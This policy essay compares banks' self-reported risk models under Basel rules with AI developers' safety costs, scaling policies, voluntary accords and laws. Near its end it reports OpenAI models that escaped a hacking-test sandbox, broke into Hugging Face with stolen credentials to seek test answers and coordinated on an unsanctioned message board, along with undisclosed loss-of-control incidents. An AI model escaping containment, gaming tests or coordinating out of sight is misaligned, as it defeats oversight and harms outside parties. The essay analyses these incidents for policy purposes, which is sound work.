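German banks moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans using confidential records from Germany's central bank.

The main test compares default estimates for companies that borrowed from more than one such bank. Suppose a company has a loan from one bank that has already moved it to the new approach, and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, which doesn't depend on the terms of either loan. But only the first bank can reduce its required capital with a low estimate. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent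 lower than estimates that did not. At a typical level of risk, that difference reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

Actual default rates were also higher than the banks' low estimates. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76 percent more than they had to hold. The estimates were too low in every year to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so a surprise recession cannot explain this. Estimates for loans still under the standard approach showed no similar bias.

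The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates from companies' accounts. The errors were also largest where a low estimate saved the most capital, such as at banks with little capital to spare and on loans to apparently safe companies.

Outright falsification seems unlikely to explain most of this. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new approach, its estimate for that borrower did not change noticeably. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A loan officer may, for example, lend to companies that the model rates as safe and leave out bad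 news that isn't one of the model's inputs. A supervisor who checks the model's mathematics would not detect this.

Only large banks could afford the new systems. These banks increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the standard weights, so the rule helped expand the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

### American lenders and trading desks

American evidence comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks share one large loan and each estimates the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The effect remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, and it was larger for big, risky and hard-to-judge loans. In an earlier version, they found that banks' estimates of the average default probability across a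 portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point. Under the Basel formula, lowering the estimate from 2 percent to 1 percent would cut required capital by about a fifth.

Comparing banks' risk estimates can't by itself show which bank is right. But the estimates from banks with little capital also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they were probably less informative as well as more optimistic.

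Banks have used their own models for trading risk since the late 1990s. Value-at-risk is the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in 100. The capital charge is a multiple of the value-at-risk that the bank reports:

trading capital = k × reported value-at-risk

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, a set of slides by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, explains that regulators raise k when a bank has had too many exceptions in the past year, meaning days on which it lost more than its reported figure. Under the original Basel rules, k ranged from 3 to 4.

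That penalty was rather small. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is 100 but it reports 70. It would need capital of 300 if it reported honestly, but at first it needs only 210. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, the bank should have about 13 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, instead of the two or three expected from an accurate model. The multiplier then rises to its maximum of 4, which raises the capital requirement to 280, still less than 300. The real deterrent was supervisors' power to order a bank with that many exceptions to fix its model.

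Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after they lost equity. In a 2014 draft, they reported a threefold increase after a fairly large (one-standard-deviation) fall in equity. The same pattern could appear if bad luck both reduced a bank's equity and made markets more volatile. To address this, they also examined a point in the Basel rules where the expected gain from underreporting changes abruptly, and the results again suggested that banks were trying to save capital. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain and capital mattered most.

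In late January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase office that had repeatedly exceeded an internal limit on value-at-risk adopted a new model that roughly halved the reported figure. The office went on to lose more than $6 billion. The bank later found an arithmetic error in one of the model's spreadsheets that had made risk look lower. Even when nobody plans such an error, incentives can let it go unnoticed, because staff have less reason to look for a mistake that helps them stay within a limit.

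American regulators later changed their rules to capture market risk more fully, but according to Sizova, banks then reported lower risk and underreported it more often.

### The case for internal models

Critics can easily exaggerate how much banks' risk estimates differ. In 2013 the Basel Committee published tests in which banks calculated the risk of identical imaginary portfolios. For one diversified trading portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. For loans, 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. If every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10 percent, the differences in their estimates would have moved the most extreme banks' ratios up or down by up to 2 percentage points, but most ratios would have stayed much closer to 10 percent.

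But the Committee also examined the loans and other assets of about 100 large banks. It judged that real differences in what the banks owned explained up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights, so giving every bank the same weight would have misstated the risk of most of them.

Lenders can also disagree honestly about the same borrower. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses American supervisory data to trace differences in lenders' risk estimates partly to their credit models and private information, as well as to banks' incentives. Borrowers paid more for loans on which the lenders' models gave different estimates, so the disagreement seems to have reflected some real uncertainty.

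Standard weights have failed badly too. European banks could give Greek government bonds a risk weight of zero until Greece imposed heavy losses on its private creditors in 2012. Banks' models generally assign lower risk to safer loans. The German results cast more doubt on the level of the estimates, which determines how much capital a bank has, than on the ranking of loans.

### Limits on what a low estimate can save

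After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly let banks keep using their own models but reduced how much they could gain from optimistic risk estimates. Basel III, which the Committee first issued in 2010, raised the amount and quality of capital that banks need. It also added a leverage ratio, similar to the simple ratio of the early 1980s, that requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England reported in 2012 that, among about 100 large banks, simple leverage ratios from before the crisis were better predictors of failure than risk-weighted ratios.

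The old weakness also came back, because the leverage ratio treats American government bonds like any other asset, which can discourage banks from holding them. Regulators relaxed the American version for the largest banks, and by October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*).

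In a stress test, the supervisor sets the severity of a hypothetical recession and, in the United States, uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. This takes the most important judgement away from the bank. The first American test, in 2009, found that 10 of 19 large banks needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital. Banks have long complained that the tests are secretive and that the results jump from year to year. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would improve transparency and public accountability. Openness may help people catch the Fed's mistakes, but a bank that knows the models can also choose assets that happen to do well in them.

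The output floor, part of the final Basel III package of 2017, deals with the models most directly. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If a bank held only company loans with a standard weight of 100 percent, and its models assigned them 35 percent, the floor would raise its risk-weighted assets from 35 to 72.5 percent of the value of the loans.

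| Rule | Capital required per 100 of loans |
|---|---|
| Standard weights | 8.00 |
| The bank's models, without a floor | 2.80 |
| 3% leverage ratio | 3.00 |
| The bank's models, with a 72.5% output floor | 5.80 |

Once the floor applies, lowering a risk estimate further doesn't reduce the capital a bank must hold. This limits the damage from bad estimates but doesn't make them more accurate. An honest bank whose loans really are that safe gets no reduction either, so it has some reason to replace them with riskier ones.

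### What Basel III was supposed to cost

In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks around the world, predicted that the planned reforms would leave the combined output of the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent lower by 2015 than it would otherwise have been. That December a group of economists from central banks and other official bodies predicted that the loss would peak at 0.22 percent after almost nine years.

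The gap is about 14 to 1, wider than the one between carmakers' and regulators' airbag forecasts, but the two forecasts are not quite comparable. The banks' figure covered a broader set of reforms over a shorter period, while the official one assumed that banks would raise their capital ratios by only 1.3 percentage points. According to the Basel Committee, large international banks' ratios rose from about 7 percent in 2011 to about 13 percent roughly a decade later. Scaling the official estimate up to a 6-point rise gives a loss of about 1 percent, which is much more than officials announced but a third of what the banks predicted.

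Nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without Basel III. In a 2022 evaluation, the Basel Committee concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient, and found no considerable evidence that they had reduced lending or raised banks' cost of capital. However, the Committee was assessing its own work, and very low interest rates may have hidden some of the cost. When European regulators abruptly raised requirements for some banks in 2011, Gropp and colleagues found that those banks cut lending rather than raise new equity. A sudden increase can evidently hurt borrowers, even if a gradual one does little harm to the economy overall.

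### The final rules in late 2026

Nine years after the Committee agreed on the output floor, the United States still had not put the final package into effect. But American banks already face a stricter limit on their models in one respect. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest banks must calculate capital under both the standard and the model-based approach and use whichever requires more capital.

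In 2023 the regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banking groups by an estimated 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against them, and a 2024 revision reduced the increase to 9 percent for the very largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The regulators issued new proposals in March 2026, after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls significant backlash. Together with the stress-test changes, these would cut the largest banks' requirements for the highest-quality capital by 4.8 percent, and smaller banks' requirements by more, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The Basel part alone would raise requirements by an average of 1.4 percent for some banks, according to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*. The cuts come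 mainly from other parts of the package, such as a smaller surcharge for the largest banks.

For banks with at least $700 billion in assets, the same proposal would replace the current approaches that rely on internal models with standard methods, according to Orrick (2026). A regulator can thus stop relying on banks' own risk estimates while also requiring less capital.

A companion proposal, which revises the standard approach that most banks use, would correct an omission in how banks count their capital. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had left unrealised losses on some of its bonds out of its reported capital, as the rules for a bank of its size allowed. Midsize banks would have to start counting such losses in stages from January 2027. The Federal Reserve planned to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed,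 2026).

The European Union began applying most of its version in January 2025. Its output floor started at 50 percent, rose to 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with temporary concessions for some mortgages and company loans. At 55 percent, the imaginary bank above needs 4.40 of capital for every 100 of loans. The EU postponed the rules on trading risk twice, the second time to January 2027, because it didn't want its banks to bear a cost that their American rivals had so far avoided.

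Britain's regulator gave a similar reason in January 2025, when it delayed its version by a year, to January 2027. It wanted to see what the United States would do, and cited competitiveness and growth. It later proposed delaying the part on internal models of trading risk by another year.

A national capital rule binds a bank's local rivals, but large banks also compete across borders for trading business and corporate loans. Each regulator therefore has some of the same reasons to wait as a carmaker whose rivals leave out a safety feature. The Basel accords were supposed to solve that problem, but the Basel Committee can't force anyone to follow them. Even the American proposal that Britain and the EU waited for departs from the international standard in places, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*.

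## What safety costs AI developers and what they adopt

Banks have to report their margin of safety as a sum of money, but AI developers publish much less about what their safeguards cost. The most exact figures are for filters that block dangerous requests. For most other safety work, including testing a new model before release, there seems to be no public figure in money.

### Filters and missing training data

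Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's 2024 plans, the classifier that checks answers updates its score as the text appears, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. The classifiers mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, such as help with biological weapons.

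*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports that this protection takes 23.7 percent more computing when the model runs. The filters also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computing the protection needs. A very light check, which partly reuses the main model's calculations, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic put the system's added computing at about 1 percent, and the filters refused about one ordinary request in 2,000.

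For a developer that spends 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models, filtering all traffic would cost about 12 cents per dollar of revenue with the 2025 version and half a cent with the 2026 version. These figures exclude researchers' pay and the revenue lost when customers leave after a wrongful refusal.

Filters work only while the developer runs the model. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download them and run the model without a filter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

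The safeguard is mostly meant to cause that loss. The loss is a drawback only to the extent that customers wanted the same skills for honest work, such as testing their own networks, or that the model became worse at other tasks, which a hacking score doesn't measure.

### Six weeks in a close race

Delay may hurt a developer more than the expense of computing does. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.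 If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

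Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the pause cost. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the real delay is shorter than six weeks. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not see the announcement as a serious loss, but rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking may also have affected the price.

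*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic's voluntary delay is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

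Most published figures on testing are about its schedule. Anthropic used to promise a full round of tests for dangerous abilities every three months, and once finished a round three days late. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Under it, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

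Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps that separation.

| When a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
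| Help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its present filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
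| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automate AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that even the most capable states can't steal or misuse it |

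Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security near RAND Security Level 4 for the second and fourth thresholds. That standard is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had committed to such security on its own under its old policy.

Anthropic says it changed the policy because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

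The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and the duty to show that any model crossing it was acceptably safe. Anthropic did not entirely escape scrutiny, since it had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage.

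The threshold that replaced it is also hard to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling is demanding because it means fitting two years' growth into one. If the effective scale of AI systems normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed without AI tools.

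### Criticism and a partial defence

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first. A company that had promised to pause would have drawn heavy public scrutiny if it released a model without adequate safeguards. Now it can publish a report admitting that the risk is too high and release the model anyway, which they expect to cause less reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. It has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

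Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably after studying it closely. The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 weakened none of the existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised regular reports on overall risk that cover some models it uses only internally, which no other leading developer publishes in a structured way. They conclude that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defence, but it also suggests that Anthropic would have broken the original promise once it became expensive to keep.

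They also argued that a company with a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since partly addressed that criticism by proposing mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, and limits on the pace of development.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now ties three commitments to what its rivals do.

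- If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match them, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

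None of these applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has said it remains free to pause in that situation and would strongly consider doing so. According to Amodei, the delay Anthropic announced in November was a voluntary one of this kind.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that one developer's security measures have much less value to society unless others adopt them too.

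Amodei says competition can also encourage safety, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The claim is plausible, but it rests on Amodei's own experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low.

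In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI at the White House, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the participants as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the government was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

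### What the law requires

Developers' own frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. All three laws leave most of the measuring to the developer.

| Law | What it demands | Who does the measuring |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure, and a safety programme that the developer designs and must follow | The developer |
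| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | The developer |
| EU AI Act, with fines available since August 2026 | A programme to assess and reduce the most serious risks, with reports to regulators | The developer, often with outside evaluators, though the European Commission can run its own tests |
| US pre-release framework, set up by executive order in June 2026 | Early access to the model, on a nominally voluntary basis | The government |

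SB 53 requires developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

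New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have required a safety outcome by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

The EU comes closest to requiring a result. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale accidents and loss of control. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead only if its model stays within that limit. It must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

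The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption may cover such tests.

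In the United States, the June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and says it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what result, if any, a model must achieve.

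Amodei wants Congress to block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and a developer that complied would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

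## Which parts of the industrial record apply to AI developers

Anyone who expects AI developers to follow the path of carmakers is relying on four claims:

- Safety measures are cheap, or will become cheap.
- Some firms can profit by adopting them early.
- A mandate then removes the advantage of rivals that leave them out.
- After that, nearly every product has them.

All four claims eventually held for front airbags. The airbags became much cheaper, Mercedes profited from them early, and a mandate put them in every new car. Refineries and banks had mandates too, but complying on paper did not always make them safe.

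In a 2019 forum post, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Eli Rose asked what good it would do to build a safe AI system if less safe ones outsold it. A very safe car protects few people if hardly anyone buys it. Paul Christiano replied that if safety solutions cost little, getting developers to adopt them might take only fairly mild coordination. There are few developers, and the leaders might all invest in safety if the moral case were clear and the cost low. A leader could also bear some handicap, roughly in line with the size of its lead. But he added that people can't drive safe cars, however much they care about safety, if nobody knows how to build them.

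Eli Rose took this to mean that coordination becomes much easier once safety reduces efficiency by less than about 10 percent. Leike later thought that even a 10 percent loss might be too much.

### Arbel's "Volvo moment"

Arbel wants American AI to have a "Volvo moment", and proposes to bring it about with rewards, because there is little political appetite for mandates in the United States. The proposals include:

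- a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which rewarded companies for developing drugs for rare diseases
- a tax reduction, perhaps 10 percent, for customers who buy AI services certified as safe
- priority in government purchasing for developers that lead on safety
- patents on safety methods, which the owner would have to license to rivals at modest rates
- a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year

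In the adoption condition, the research credit lowers the fixed cost f, the tax reduction for customers raises v, and the medal raises r. Arbel argues that developers have plenty of money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got only 1 or 2 percent.

Developers could claim the research credit for work they would have done anyway, because much of the research that makes a model safer also makes it more capable. Arbel proposes audits and doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to misuse a modest subsidy, but they could misuse it by relabelling ordinary research as safety research.

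Arbel cites an OSHA programme that honours workplaces for safety as evidence that prestige works. Its members have about half the usual injury rate, but safe workplaces are also the most likely to apply. The Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before it exploded, so a low rate doesn't rule out a disaster.

Volvo is a better example of a firm building a reputation on safety than of rivals following a firm's lead. American carmakers were slow to adopt its seat belt design, even though it was free to use.

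### Whether a known fix exists

Arbel concedes, "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." Filters against dangerous requests come closest, since developers know how to build them and can measure how many attacks they stop. Nobody has a comparable device that reliably keeps a model working toward its user's goals. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects researchers to solve such problems piecemeal and never perfectly.

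The airbag is the closest industrial case to AI, and it is mildly discouraging because 28 years passed between the first proposed rule and the requirement that every new car have airbags. Companies found a way to control vinyl chloride much sooner, but that case is less comparable because inspectors could measure the gas in the air.

### Whether tests can measure safety

Unlike cars in crash tests, AI models can respond to the test itself, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when it was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

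KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods. The research institute METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

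Banks' estimates of their own risk are the closest precedent, because there too the party under examination could influence the result. That precedent is discouraging. Outside testers could help, as they did with cars, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of them can use a model only as an ordinary customer can. British and American government institutes that got earlier access found problems that developers fixed before release.

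Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each giving auditors access to more of a company's private information. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Who gets hurt, and how often

A business will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that doesn't interfere with other companies' computers. The closest case is pedestrian protection in cars, which spread slowly even where buyers cared a great deal about their own safety, so AI safeguards for third parties may spread slowly too. The two kinds of harm overlap, since an agent that ignores instructions may hurt both its user and other people.

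Accident statistics for AI are also scarce. Kahane could estimate how well each car safety device worked because thousands of people died on the roads each year, but nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes that have not happened. Refineries are the closest case, but major refinery explosions are too rare to show whether a rule works.

Smaller failures are more common and could serve as a warning, as leaks could have at Texas City. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the California attorney general's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Outsiders therefore knew of about a third at most. Even the full count would not give a failure rate without the number of tests, and a developer that looks harder for failures will find more.

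### Whether rules can keep up

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, shows how quickly the bill's definition of those models would have become outdated. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. One forecast put the cost of that much computing at $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell by a steady percentage each year, it would drop below $100 million after about 16 months, and the bill would not cover a model trained then with just over 10²⁶ calculations.

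The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025, needed about 3 percent of that computing but beat leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

The airbag rule is again the closest case. It took 28 years, which is discouraging for any law that depends on a particular device or number. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, because developers update their models almost weekly. California's current law partly does this, because it also takes a developer's revenue into account. A management-based standard goes out of date more slowly, since it can require a firm to repeat its analysis whenever the product changes, but OSHA's version needed more inspectors than the agency had. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

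Lindsey also describes a rule that stayed in force after it stopped serving its purpose. From 1865 British law required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but it later applied equally to one-ton cars. In 1896 Parliament repealed the flag rule and raised the limit to 14 mph. Critics say Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the delay, a claim Lindsey reports but does not try to prove.

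### Whether foreign rivals must comply

American car standards apply to every new car sold in the United States, including imports. Arbel's tax reduction for customers would similarly reach foreign developers, because their customers would qualify only if the developer had certification. But rules about sales cannot stop a foreign developer from losing control of a model during testing, and people can download an open-weight model from abroad without buying anything.

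Bank capital is a closer case to AI than cars are. It is also a discouraging one, because Britain and the European Union delayed some of their rules while they waited for the United States. Christiano made the same point about AI in an essay quoted in the replies to Eli Rose, arguing that a country that held back its own developers could fall behind a less careful one. Ball sees no current path to a global regime and would start with domestic rules that other countries could copy.

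### Reasons for more optimism

AI has some advantages over the older industries. Few companies build the most capable models, so governments can identify them and they can negotiate with one another. Twenty carmakers kept a joint promise on automatic braking. But the number of companies that matter for safety may grow. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which lets many more firms offer it.

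Software safeguards are also cheap to copy. A carmaker has to buy an airbag for every car, while a developer that learns a rival's method mainly pays to adapt and run it. This makes adoption cheaper but does not create demand, as Volvo's free seat belt patent showed.

Business customers may supply some of that demand. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies and government agencies would rely on independent audits when choosing an AI supplier, much as car buyers rely on crash ratings. Insurers could offer better terms to firms that use audited models. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. The argument is good where failures hurt the customer or its insurer, but weaker where they hurt other people.

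### Liability and private certification

The law can also make developers pay for harm to outsiders. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found negligence because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Under the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse weak safeguards by showing that its rivals' were just as weak. Liability does less to prevent accidents too large for any company to pay for. In 1957 Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance the industry could obtain, even though an accident could cause more harm than that.

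Ball worries that lawsuits would leave judges and juries without technical expertise to write the first AI safety standards. A telephone company is not liable when a customer uses its lines for fraud, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection if they earn it. The proposal works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which certifies it and audits it every year.
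3. A certified developer is protected from negligence and similar claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection.

The last step gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier and, as with the nuclear utilities in INPO, some interest in one another's conduct. But there are so few leading developers that revoking one licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a government might hesitate to do it. Private certifiers might also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball, give that warning about auditors with a few large clients, citing the collapse of the energy company Enron. They also cite the 737 MAX as a warning against letting companies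 certify themselves.

The protection would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Fifteen months before the break-in, Ball used the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and defrauded people online, and said OpenAI should probably be liable.

### The break-in as a reason to regulate

Americans died on the roads in large numbers for decades before Congress acted in 1966. Officials have responded much faster to a single break-in that killed nobody, even though one incident can't provide statistics as those deaths did.

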